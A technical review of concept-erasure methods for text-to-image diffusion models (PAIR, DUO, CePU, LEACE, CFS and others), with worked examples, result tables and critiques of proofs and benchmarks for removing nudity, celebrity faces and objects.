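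PAIR doesn't use a preference loss. The frozen original model receives a noisy copy of the unwanted image and predicts its noise twice, once guided by the safe picture and caption and once by the unsafe ones. The model in training receives only the unsafe caption and learns to predict

ε_safe − η ( ε_unsafe − ε_safe ), with η = 7.

If one number in the prediction is 1.0 under safe guidance and 1.2 under unsafe guidance, the target is −0.4. The model learns to go past the safe prediction, away from the unsafe one. ESD's target has the same form but uses an empty prompt where PAIR uses the safe picture and caption, so it doesn't specify what to draw instead. A second training phase repeats the procedure with captions alone, because users will supply only text.

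PAIR trains an adapter with 0.05% as many parameters as the whole model and uses Fisher information to initialize it. Fisher information estimates how sensitive the loss is to each weight from the average squared gradient. Kim and colleagues compute it separately for the unsafe and safe images, then divide the unsafe value by the safe one. A weight with an unsafe value of 0.04 and a safe value of 0.01 gets a ratio of 4, while one with 0.04 for both gets a ratio of 1, since changing it would affect safe images just as much. The adapter starts out concentrated on the parts of the network with high ratios.

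The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that contain nudity, for ordinary test prompts and two attacks. MMA is a set of adversarial prompts, and RECE is a competing method that edits the weights using a formula. Structural similarity compares each image with the original model's image for the same prompt.

| Method | Test prompts | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | FID | Structural similarity |
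|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% | 17.56 | – |
| ESD | 8.0% | 30.1% | 67.4% | 18.65 | 74.6 |
| RECE | 6.3% | 40.6% | 8.4% | 17.52 | 72.0 |
| PAIR | 2.7% | 7.5% | 20.0% | 16.93 | 75.1 |

PAIR has the best balance here, though RECE resists Ring-A-Bell better. PAIR's images also match harmless prompts slightly less well than any rival's in the paper's main comparison, scoring 25.1 against the original model's 26.5. That comparison omits DUO, the most obvious rival.

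### How much do the image pairs contribute?

Kim and colleagues' ablations are better evidence on this question than anything in the DUO paper. Replacing ESD's target with the paired one cut the share of images with nudity from 8.0% to 6.7% when they trained the whole model, from 12.0% to 4.3% with an ordinary adapter, and from 6.3% to 2.7% with the Fisher-based start. All the reported shares are multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests 300 test images, so the first reduction would be four images and the last eleven.

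They also deliberately corrupted the pairs by using the same picture twice or reversing the order. Corrupting a quarter of the pairs raised the share of nudity only from 2.7% to 3.3%, and corrupting all of them raised it to 11.3%. That is still far below the original model's 51%, probably because the captions still supplied the right direction. Text seems to remove much of the nudity, and accurate image pairs remove most of what is left.

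Another test used a weaker editor, essentially SDEdit, which added noise to the unwanted image and denoised it with a negative prompt. The share of images with nudity rose to 5.0%, and structural similarity fell from 75.1 to 74.2. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a stronger commercial editor, the share was 2.3%. Better pairs therefore help, but even the weaker editor's pairs gave better results on the test prompts than any rival in the main comparison.

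The share was 6.7% with 100 pairs and 2.3% with 10,000. Making 1,000 pairs took about 83 minutes on one graphics processor, and the unlearning took another 24 minutes.

PAIR also reduced nudity in newer generators. In FLUX.1-dev the share fell from 37% to 5.7%, compared with 9.3% for ESD. In SDXL it fell from 30% to 12%, compared with 18% for ESD, but ESD kept the pictures closer to the originals.

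### Pairing contexts instead of keywords

Pairs can also consist of text alone. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, start from methods that train a model to treat an unwanted name as a neutral term. They add the same context c to both, so that the model learns to draw "Henry Cavill waving" as it would draw "a man waving":

L = ‖ε_θ(c + unwanted) − ε₀(c + neutral)‖².

A language model writes the contexts. Both images in the pair show waving, so the image generator only has to change the man's identity.

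In their experiment on objects, the model had to forget five kinds of object and keep others. This experiment isolates the effect of pairing better than any test of DUO or PAIR, because adding contexts only to the unwanted side gives the model the same variety of prompts without the pairing. AP searches for related concepts to protect during unlearning.

| Method | Contexts | Unwanted objects erased | Other objects kept |
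|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | None | 89.1% | 47.0% |
| ESD | Unwanted side only | 98.7% | 35.0% |
| ESD | Both sides | 95.4% | 73.0% |
| AP | None | 92.2% | 60.6% |
| AP | Unwanted side only | 98.2% | 45.4% |
| AP | Both sides | 94.2% | 74.1% |

Varied prompts without pairing erase more but cause more collateral damage. Pairing reverses that damage but loses some of the erasure. The loss is larger on a stricter test, which counts an object as erased only if it isn't among a classifier's five best guesses. On that test, ESD erased 95.8% with varied but unpaired prompts and 82.1% with paired ones.

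For nudity, the original model produced 743 detected exposed body parts on a set of 4,703 prompts. AP reduced this to 355, and adding paired contexts reduced it to 172. FID also improved, from 14.71 to 14.21. But the Ring-A-Bell attack still succeeded 39% of the time in its strongest setting, down from 54%. Text pairs may leave more of the concept recoverable by such attacks than image pairs do, although the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. The benefit also depends on the erasure method. UCE needs a different version of paired contexts, which blends them into the internal representation of the concept's name, and this version made UCE worse at erasing the video game character Mario.

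### Generators that need only a few steps

Many generators in use are distilled, or trained to do in two to eight steps what the original model does in 50 or more. Patel, Fang and colleagues found that DUO's loss suits these models poorly (*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2026).

In an ordinary diffusion model, the predicted noise implies a prediction of the finished image, f = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ) / √α_t. The squared error in f is always (1 − α_t)/α_t times the squared error in the noise, so raising one raises the other. Some distilled models also blend the noisy input into their output, in proportions that vary with time, so this relationship no longer holds. Using the error in the finished image directly didn't solve the problem, because it doesn't account for the fact that the model should predict nearly the same finished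 image from any noise level, which is what lets it generate images in a few steps.

CePU, a method by Patel and colleagues, bases its loss on that property. It adds the same noise to an image at two levels, 20 time steps apart out of 1,000, and takes the squared difference between the two predicted images. This consistency error replaces the noise error in Δ. Training lowers the consistency error for the safe image and raises it for the unwanted one. A second term keeps the model's predictions for safe images and prompts close to the original model's.

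The derivation drops some interactions between time steps. Patel and colleagues give an example in which the exact reward is +½ and their approximation is −½, so the approximation can have the wrong sign. The evidence for the approximation comes from the experiments.

In one of these, they removed Angelina Jolie's face from two distilled models using 64 pairs. They made each pair by adding noise to a portrait up to 0.6T and denoising it under a prompt with a neutral term such as "a woman" in place of the name. A face classifier then checked the results:

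| Model | Method | Recognized as Jolie | Other celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper V8 | Original | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| DreamShaper V8 | DUO | 0% | 26.2% |
| DreamShaper V8 | CePU | 0% | 55.1% |
| DreamShaper V7 | Original | 79.7% | 69.1% |
| DreamShaper V7 | DUO | 28.1% | 42.2% |
| DreamShaper V7 | CePU | 18.8% | 49.6% |

Both methods used the same pairs, so the differences in their results come from the training objective. Even with good pairs, the first model lost more than half of its ability to draw other celebrities after training with DUO, and neither method fully erased the face from the second model.

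The number of exposed body parts detected in SD-Turbo's images fell from 876 to 98 with DUO and to 6 with CePU. On DreamShaper V8, it fell from 3,120 to 301 with DUO and to 130 with CePU, but DUO altered harmless pictures less than CePU did on that model. Editing a distilled model directly saves time. In one comparison, unlearning first and distilling afterward took about 24 hours and left 20 detections, while applying CePU to the distilled model took 15 minutes and left 19.

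For objects, Patel and colleagues gave up on pairs because there is no obvious safe counterpart to a church. They dropped the safe image from the preference loss and kept the term that protects other objects. Averaged over ten classes, accuracy on the unwanted object fell from 64.1% to 0%, and accuracy on the other objects fell only from 62.2% to 60.9%. Matched pairs may therefore be unnecessary when an engineer can list what the model should keep. (PAIR makes pairs for objects by editing the object out of the scene.)

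### How much noise should the edit add?

The two SDEdit recipes differ in how much of the original image they keep. Under Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the original image has a weight √α_t of about 0.24 at 0.75T and 0.40 at 0.6T. Too little noise leaves some of the unwanted content in place, so the pair barely differs in the feature the model should forget (b in the two-weight model). If there is too much noise, the rest of the scene (a) changes as well, and at time T the method amounts to generating a new image.

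The exact level seems not to matter much within a moderate range. When Patel and colleagues tried different levels for nudity, the number of detections and the changes to harmless pictures differed only slightly. Accidental differences between the two pictures probably vary from pair to pair, so they partly cancel out over many pairs, as in the proof by Bai and colleagues. Filtering can also remove edits that changed too little, as Park and colleagues do with a nudity detector, or too much, as Kim and colleagues do with a similarity score.

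Neither filter would catch a small change that the editor makes every time, such as brightening the room whenever it adds clothes to the person. Kim and colleagues list such biases among the problems they haven't yet studied.

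## Suppressing one celebrity's face by editing internal representations

DUO and PAIR use pairs of images to change an image generator's weights. An engineer can instead edit the model's activations each time it generates an image. The simplest such edit subtracts the activations' component along one direction that encodes the unwanted concept. The engineer has to choose the direction and how much to subtract.

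### The smallest linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023) answers both questions for linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its numbers. It counts a concept as erased when no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that always gives the same answer. The paper proves that this happens exactly when the average activation is the same in every class.

Half of the proof relies on the usual loss functions being convex. This means a linear classifier's average loss can't be lower than it would be if every example were replaced by the average of its class. If all the class averages are equal, those replacements are identical, so the classifier can't use them to tell the classes apart.

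Many edits equalize the class averages, and LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared change. Suppose one class contains the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the other contains (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the second number needs to change. Setting it to zero equalizes the averages with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first number, which also equalizes them, with a mean squared change of only 1. The first number carries no information about the class but helps predict the second, so LEACE can use it to restore part of what the erasure would otherwise remove.

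The general formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ),

where μ is the average activation and W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that subtracting a single concept direction is a special case of LEACE for data that already has this form.

The smaller edit does less harm to the model's other abilities. In one experiment, the researchers erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model. Its error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations.

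They also removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy in predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often it predicted women's and men's professions correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158.

The guarantee also covers only convex losses, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about measures based on ranking. Suppose that along some direction one class has the values 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the other has four zeros. Both averages are zero, so LEACE would change nothing. A cutoff at −0.5 would still sort seven of the eight examples correctly, and a nonlinear classifier could separate all eight.

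### Sparse autoencoders

One person's identity is a much narrower concept than gender, and a direction that encodes Barack Obama may also encode politicians in general. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (CFS), Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) try to separate the individual from the group with a sparse autoencoder.

A single number in a network's activations often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations h as a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs h from that list:

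z = TopK( ReLU( W_enc h + b ) ), ĥ = W_dec z.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the few largest. Training minimizes the difference between h and ĥ. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can recognize, though nothing guarantees this.

CFS works on the text encoder, which turns a prompt into 77 lists of activations, one for each token (a word, part of a word or padding). Shivam and colleagues trained one autoencoder on activations from the encoder's ninth layer, using 4,000 prompts that name 100 celebrities. Training took about two hours, and they use the same autoencoder for every person they want to suppress.

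### The target direction and the projection

To suppress Obama, the method treats the prompts that name him as the forget set and all the others as the retain set. It scores each feature by

S = (m_f − 0.1 m_r) / (s_f + s_r),

where m_f and m_r are the feature's average activations in the two sets, and s_f and s_r are its standard deviations. A high score means that the feature is reliably more active when the prompt names Obama. The method keeps the 48 highest-scoring features. At each token position it takes the difference between the two average feature lists, μ_f − μ_r, sets all the other features to zero, and scales the result to length one. Call this direction u.

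When a user enters a prompt, CFS makes three calculations for each token:

1. It measures the alignment, α = max( 0, (z − μ_r) · u ).
2. It computes the counterfactual features, z′ = z − sαu, where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
3. It converts only the change back into activations, h′ = h − sα W_dec u.

Because the third step leaves the rest of h untouched, the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't affect prompts that need no edit.

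Suppose there are only two features, one for Obama and one for presidents. The retain average is (0, 1) and the forget average is (4, 4). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so u is (0.8, 0.6). An Obama prompt with features (5, 4) differs from the retain average by (5, 3), so its alignment with u is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8. At full strength, the new features are (5, 4) − 5.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.52).

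The last column of the table shows what would happen if the method subtracted the same amount, 5.8, from every prompt:

| Prompt | Features | Alignment | After projection | After fixed subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | (5, 4) | 5.8 | (0.36, 0.52) | (0.36, 0.52) |
| Joe Biden | (0, 4) | 1.8 | (−1.44, 2.92) | (−4.64, 0.52) |
| A chef | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (−4.64, −3.48) |

The fixed edit resembles *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025), which adds the same vector to the text representation for every prompt. CFS leaves the chef unchanged and degrades the depiction of Biden less than the fixed edit does.

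### What the proposition guarantees

Shivam and colleagues prove that the edit reduces a positive alignment q to (1 − s)q and leaves a negative one unchanged. Even at full strength, the edit therefore can't push a prompt past the boundary, whereas subtracting a fixed amount can. At full strength, z′ is also the closest point to z that has no positive alignment.

These guarantees concern one direction in the autoencoder's feature space and don't protect neighboring concepts, as Shivam and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, Biden loses about a quarter of his "president" feature, and his "Obama" feature becomes −1.44, a value the autoencoder itself could never produce because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. CFS measures alignment from the average of prompts about other people, so unless those prompts all have the same alignment, some will lie on Obama's side of the average and be affected.

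The projection also doesn't erase the concept in the sense that LEACE requires. If the other prompts have alignments of −1 and 1, the edit changes these to −1 and 0, which average −0.5, while the Obama prompts move to 0. Because the averages still differ, a linear classifier given the edited features can still get some information about who was named. If part of Obama's identity lies outside the 48 features, the projection doesn't change it.

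### The rival methods

Shivam and colleagues compared CFS with six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of these change the weights.

ESD comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs only the concept's name, c. The model generates a partly denoised image x_t from the name, and a frozen copy predicts the noise twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt. The model then learns to predict

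ε₀(x_t) − η ( ε₀(x_t, c) − ε₀(x_t) )

when it sees the name, a target of the same form as PAIR's. One version of ESD trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, and mainly affects prompts that contain the name. Another trains the remaining layers and removes the concept more broadly, which suits nudity better than an artist's style.

UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculates new weights without any training. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the text representation c of a word by a matrix W. UCE looks for the matrix that minimizes

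Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²,

where W₀ is the original matrix. The first sum runs over the concepts to erase and makes each produce the output of a substitute cᵢ*, such as "art" for an artist's name. The second runs over a list of concepts to preserve. The solution is a single formula, which takes less than a minute to compute. Image quality held up when the researchers erased 100 artists but collapsed at 500, with FID rising from 15 to 72.

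The other four methods act while the model generates an image. SLD changes the guidance at each step to steer away from a concept, much like a negative prompt. Concept Steerers adds fixed vectors in the text encoder, and One-Step adds them in the image network.

SAeUron, by Cywiński and Deja (2025), applies a sparse autoencoder to the image network at every denoising step. It finds features that are active mainly when the unwanted concept is present and multiplies them by a negative number. On a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, it removed the unwanted object in 84% of images and still drew the other objects correctly in 90%. ESD and UCE removed the unwanted object more often (92% and 94%) but drew the others correctly in only 56% and 39% of images.

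Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that such multiplication often creates activations unlike any the model normally produces, which leaves visible defects in the picture. Their alternative uses the autoencoder only to locate the object, then overwrites the activations there with others from elsewhere in the same image. They didn't test CFS. Its edits are smaller and happen in the text encoder, but the −1.44 in the example suggests that it can have the same problem.

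### Eight celebrities

The targets were the politicians Barack Obama and Joe Biden, the technology executives Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, and the actors Scarlett Johansson and Bradley Cooper. Each had four neighbors whom the model should still draw. For Obama, these were Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln. Nine generic prompts, such as "businessman", tested for wider damage.

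The paper reports three net scores, each subtracting the damage to other prompts from the effect on the target. The first uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches its prompt. The second uses ArcFace, a face recognition network, to measure how much each face changed. The third measures overall visual change. For these scores, each method with an adjustable strength ran at the setting that gave it the best net CLIP score, except CFS, which always ran at full strength. The last two columns show the parts of the CLIP score with every method at full strength.

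| Method | Net CLIP score | Net face score | Net visual change | Erasure, full strength | Damage, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 0.296 | 0.636 | 0.402 | 0.306 | 0.011 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.279 | −0.077 | 0.038 | 0.479 | 0.447 |
| ESD | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.051 | 0.394 | 0.132 |
| SAeUron | 0.233 | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.450 | 0.255 |
| UCE | 0.198 | 0.543 | 0.163 | 0.235 | 0.037 |
| One-Step | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.033 | 0.438 | 0.337 |
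| SLD | 0.003 | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

At full strength, four rival methods erased more than CFS but did 12 to 41 times as much damage. CFS leads Concept Steerers by only 0.017 on the net CLIP score, a small margin for a test on eight people. Shivam and colleagues also used this score for Elon Musk, one of the eight, to choose the layer and the number of features. Using 30 features instead of 48 lowered his score from 0.375 to 0.001.

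The face score is more relevant to the task, and UCE is the closest rival on that score. The visual score is the least informative because it increases with any change to the target's picture, so a method that replaced only Obama's face would score lower than one that also replaced the room behind him.

A separate test compared faces in edited pictures with faces that the original model had drawn. With the edit at full strength, the average similarity was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for their neighbors. These averages cover only 38 target pictures and 56 neighbor pictures, because the recognition software found no face in 10 of the 48 target pictures (20.8%) and 2 of the 58 neighbor pictures (3.4%). If the aim is to draw some other person in Obama's place, a picture with no detectable face is a failure, even though it protects Obama's privacy.

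The original model doesn't always draw the same person consistently either. Across three ways of phrasing a prompt, the similarity between its pictures of the same celebrity ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66, and was above 0.45 for most of the targets. For a celebrity near the bottom of that range, a similarity of 0.160 after editing is no evidence of forgetting. And because the reference faces are generated, the test shows only that the model draws a different face than before, not how closely that face resembles the real person.

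General quality hardly changed. On 10,000 ordinary captions, FID rose from 15.71 to 16.11, and the score for how well pictures match their captions fell from 27.39 to 26.95.

CFS also responds to descriptions of a person. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the alignment that Elon Musk's name did, and in one example the edit removed him from the image generated from such a prompt. Most people's directions overlap little, but Messi's and Ronaldo's overlap more, which limits how well any method can separate them.

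Shivam and colleagues also tested CFS on nudity, where the case for it is weaker than it looks in their table, because the table omits Concept Steerers. On a standard set of prompts, CFS reduced the share of images with nudity from 17.8% to 0.47%, while ESD reduced it to 2.87%. Kim and Ghadiyaram report 0.36% for Concept Steerers on the same prompts. On the adversarial MMA prompts, 17.5% of images contained nudity with CFS and 6.0% with Concept Steerers. The two papers' results are probably comparable, since they give identical figures for the original model and ESD.

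### Does the sparse autoencoder help?

To find out, Shivam and colleagues applied the same bounded projection directly to the raw activations, with the same people, prompts and strengths:

| Measure | With autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure of the target (CLIP) | 0.387 | 0.399 |
| Damage to other prompts (CLIP) | 0.0065 | 0.0078 |
| Net CLIP score | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| Similarity of neighbors' faces to the originals | 0.848 | 0.722 |

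The raw version erases slightly more and scores higher on the paper's main measure. Most of that score therefore seems to come from measuring the alignment and limiting the edit, which don't require an autoencoder. The autoencoder's benefit is that it does less damage to the neighbors' faces. CLIP scores barely reflect this damage, because a picture of a slightly wrong Joe Biden still matches the prompt "Joe Biden" quite well. The face measure therefore deserves more weight when the goal is to keep the neighbors recognizable.

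The comparison leaves out LEACE. The raw version moves activations along the line between two averages, without the adjustment for correlated features that made the LEACE edit smaller in the four-point example. That adjustment might protect the neighbors' faces without an autoencoder.

### Switching the edit off

CFS doesn't change Stable Diffusion's weights. The edit is code that runs alongside the text encoder, so anyone running the model can delete it and generate Obama's face again. Shivam and colleagues say the method doesn't resist tampering, and they intend it for companies that host a model on their own servers. The edit is convenient for these companies because they can switch it on and off. Each person's stored statistics take up less than a megabyte, generation is as fast as before, and the company doesn't need a separate copy of the model for each removal request.

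Editing internal representations offers no protection for a model that anyone can download. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a nudity filter, which users could easily disable because the code was public. That was one of the reasons for developing ESD.

In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They use a sparse autoencoder to suppress the unwanted features in one cross-attention block and record what the block should then output. They then train the block to produce that output by itself, so the autoencoder is no longer needed. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, this removed four test concepts an average of 36 percentage points more often than the best rival method. Removing the edit then requires retraining the model rather than just deleting a few lines of code.

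## Erasing horses while keeping donkeys: a limit when concepts overlap

CFS had the most trouble separating Messi from Ronaldo, whose directions in the text encoder overlap. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can fully avoid this problem, because making an image generator stop drawing horses, for example, must disturb other concepts by at least a certain amount, which grows with the overlap. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) had already derived a similar limit, showing that the unavoidable loss of image fidelity grows with entanglement. Wang and colleagues also measure the overlap inside real models and compare it with the damage from thirteen methods. Their proof has serious gaps, but none of the thirteen methods avoided the trade-off in their experiments.

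### Measuring the overlap

Wang and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 1.4 a prompt p and stop halfway through denoising. They record the output of one cross-attention layer and average it over the image. The result, Φ(p), is a point in a space with many dimensions. The region for "horse" consists of the points for all prompts whose images contain a horse, plus everything within a distance ρ of them. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of this region that other concepts also occupy:

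κ = vol(horse region ∩ all other regions) / vol(horse region).

Nobody can compute such volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from 50 prompts per concept. They find the concepts whose average activations are closest to those for horses, then count the horse activations within ρ of one of these neighbors. They set ρ to the median distance between two horse activations. The estimates are 0.27 for castles, 0.77 for cats, 0.81 for horses, 0.82 for bears and 0.89 for dogs.

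Donkeys contribute little to the figure for horses. The neighbors of "horse" are mares, ponies, stallions, foals, donkeys, zebras and mules. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse activations, and donkeys alone 41%. A mare is a horse, so a model that has forgotten horses should also stop drawing mares. Similarly, the neighbors of "dog" (puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers) are all dogs. Some of what the study counts as collateral damage is therefore correct forgetting.

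### The bound

Erasure is ε-robust if no prompt produces a horse with a probability above ε. This includes indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack". The preservation error γ is the average distance by which the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts. The bound is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L,

where L limits how quickly the probability of a horse can change as the activations move. Moving them by a distance d changes the probability by at most L · d.

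If κ = 0.81, ε = 0.05 and, for illustration, L = 2, the activations for other concepts must move by at least 0.81 × 0.95 / 2 ≈ 0.38 on average. For castles, with κ = 0.27, the minimum is about 0.13. Conversely, if an engineer allows an average movement of only 0.1 when erasing horses, ε can't be lower than about 0.75, so some prompt may still produce a horse three times out of four.

The proof has three steps:

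1. Before the edit, a horse prompt produces a horse with probability 1. Afterward the probability is at most 0.05. A drop of 0.95 requires the activation to move by at least 0.95 / 2 = 0.475.
2. Other concepts share 81% of the horse region, so at least 81% of the prompts about other concepts have activations there. The edit moves these by at least 0.475 too.
3. Even if the remaining prompts don't move at all, the average movement is at least 0.81 × 0.475 ≈ 0.38.

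### Gaps in the proof

The minimum movement in the first step applies only to prompts that produce horses. A donkey prompt normally doesn't produce a horse, so robust erasure doesn't require its activation to move, even if it lies close to a horse activation. Wang and colleagues assume a minimum movement for horse activations and extend it to everything within ρ "by continuity". But continuity only guarantees similar movement for points that are close enough, and ρ is as large as the typical distance between two horse prompts. The edited model also processes the whole prompt, so it can treat "horse" and "donkey" differently even if their activations nearly coincide in one layer.

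Without this extension, the limit L still supports a weaker bound. If a donkey prompt lies within ρ of a horse prompt, the original model must draw a horse for it with probability at least 1 − Lρ. Reducing that probability to ε requires a movement of at least (1 − ε)/L − ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the minimum average falls from 0.38 to 0.30, and once ρ reaches 0.475 there is no positive minimum. The weaker bound is also less informative about donkeys, because with ρ = 0.1 and L = 2, a "donkey" prompt in the overlap would have to produce a horse at least 80% of the time before the edit.

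The second step substitutes one fraction for another. κ is the overlap divided by the size of the horse region, but the share of other prompts that fall in the overlap depends on the size of the other regions. Suppose the horse region has a volume of 100, the overlap 81, and the other regions together 10,000. If prompts are spread evenly, only 0.81% of the other prompts fall in the overlap, and the bound drops from 0.38 to 0.004. The proof assumes that this share is at least κ, which would put at least 81% of prompts about all other concepts, such as teapots and violins, in the horse region. The assumption is more plausible for an average over close relatives of the horse, but the theorem averages over every other concept.

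In the study's own measurements, erasing horses with STEREO, an aggressive method, moved the activations for neighboring concepts by about 9.0 on average and those for unrelated concepts by 2.1. A separate test with pairs of prompts gave an L of about 0.174. After the erasure, the model still produced horses for 7.5% of indirect prompts, and using that figure as ε gives a minimum shift of 4.3. The average shift for neighboring concepts exceeds this minimum, but an average taken mostly over unrelated concepts probably would not.

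Finally, moving an activation doesn't necessarily make the image worse. L sets a maximum for how much the image's content changes with a given movement, but the proof would need a minimum. The table compares STEREO with ESD, which trains the model away from a concept's name. Neighbor preservation is a classifier's accuracy at recognizing the neighboring concepts in the edited model's images, divided by its accuracy on the original model's images.

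| Erased concept | Method | Movement of neighbors' activations* | Neighbor preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | ESD | 235.4 | 93.5% |
| Dog | STEREO | 257.0 | 1.8% |
| Castle | ESD | 128.4 | 83.0% |
| Castle | STEREO | 75.9 | 32.0% |

*In a different layer and without averaging over the image, so the numbers are larger than those above.

For dogs, the two methods moved the neighbors' activations by similar distances, but almost all the neighbors were still recognizable after ESD and almost none were after STEREO. For castles, STEREO moved the neighbors' activations less than ESD did but still caused far more damage. The bound doesn't account for the direction of the movement, which evidently matters.

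### Thirteen methods on the same concepts

STEREO searches for artificial words that bring a concept back after a first round of erasure. It then suppresses all the directions these words span. SEOT leaves the weights alone and adjusts the representation of the prompt each time the model generates an image. These are the averages for both methods and some of their rivals over the five concepts (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle):

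| Method | Concept absent, direct prompts | Concept returns, indirect prompts | Neighbor preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |

The original model produced the concept for 58.7% of the indirect prompts, so SEOT prevented more than half of these cases. (STEREO's results for the individual concepts average 98.5%, so the published average of 99.8% seems to be wrong.) No method averaged both above 90% on direct erasure and above 80% on neighbor preservation. TRUST, which edits only the neurons most associated with the concept, came closest with 94.2% and 76.4%.

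Overlap can't be the only cause of the trade-off, because some methods are worse than others at both erasing and preserving. SLD erased about as much as STEREO and preserved three times as much. Even for castles, the least entangled of the five, STEREO preserved only 32% of the neighbors. AdvUnlearn erased castles completely and preserved 83%, while SEOT erased 98% and preserved 98%.

Damage tends to increase with κ. STEREO's neighbor preservation falls from 32.0% for castles to 27.6% for cats, 14.7% for horses, 13.8% for bears and 1.8% for dogs. The trend was much weaker when Wang and colleagues then tested four methods on five more concepts. Average preservation fell from 65.0% for snakes (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for cars (κ = 0.83).

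A high preservation score can also reflect incomplete erasure, as it does for snakes. ESD removed the snake from 97.9% of images and preserved 81.3% of the neighbors, one of only three results in the detailed tables with removal above 90% and preservation above 80%. But the neighbors were anacondas, boas, cobras and other snakes, and a model that still draws them hasn't robustly forgotten snakes. The removal score doesn't reflect this because the classifier chooses one label per image, so it doesn't count a picture labeled "cobra" as a snake.

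As a more exact test, Wang and colleagues calculate the value of L that would make the bound match STEREO's results. They get nearly the same value for all five original concepts, between 0.0032 and 0.0035, and take this as support for the theorem. However, they measured the movement in one layer and κ in another. Their estimates of κ for the layer where they measured the movement include 0.39 for castles and 0.36 for cats. With the estimates for that layer, the same calculation gives values of L from 0.0015 to 0.0050, so they no longer agree.

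The damage also occurs in newer models. On SDXL, ESD's neighbor preservation fell as κ rose, from 90.9% for cats to 85.0% for castles and 77.1% for dogs. On FLUX, a more recent design, it was only 36% to 41%, although ESD preserved at least 95% of unrelated concepts. Wang and colleagues couldn't estimate κ for FLUX because their substitute measure was close to 1 even for airplanes and teapots.

### What the bound implies for paired images

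None of the thirteen methods trains on paired data, so the study doesn't cover DUO or PAIR. But the theorem doesn't depend on the editing method, so it would apply to them too if its assumptions held. Better pairs could then reduce the damage only to the theorem's minimum.

The choice of image pair could still strongly affect neighboring concepts such as donkeys. Suppose an engineer uses SDEdit to replace a horse in a field with an empty field. The two pictures differ in legs, mane and fur, so the pair teaches the model to unlearn features that donkeys share. If the engineer instead turned the horse into a donkey, the pictures would differ mainly in the features that distinguish the two animals. In the two-weight model, this amounts to changing b while the shared feature, a, stays constant.

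In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) tested DUO on apples, bananas, golf balls and cats with Stable Diffusion 1.5. DUO removed the object from 91% of images and kept related objects recognizable in 76%. Two versions of ESD removed the object from 74% and 77% of images, and both kept related objects recognizable in 58%. DUO's advantage may come from its pairs or from other parts of the method, and the study doesn't measure κ. DUO did poorly on artistic styles, with 56% removed and 49% of related concepts kept.

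### Protecting what appears beside the concept

A concept can also overlap with things that often appear in the same picture. ReCARE, a method from *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is meant to protect these. For example, a model that has unlearned nudity should still be able to draw a person.

ReCARE first uses CLIP to find the words that best match pictures of the target. It groups these words by similarity, then discards the group closest to the target (words such as "naked") and the group farthest from it. A second filter removes other words that resemble the target, such as "stripped". Training keeps the model's predictions for the remaining words unchanged, and uses those words as the starting point for what the model should draw in place of the target. It also borrows STEREO's search for artificial words.

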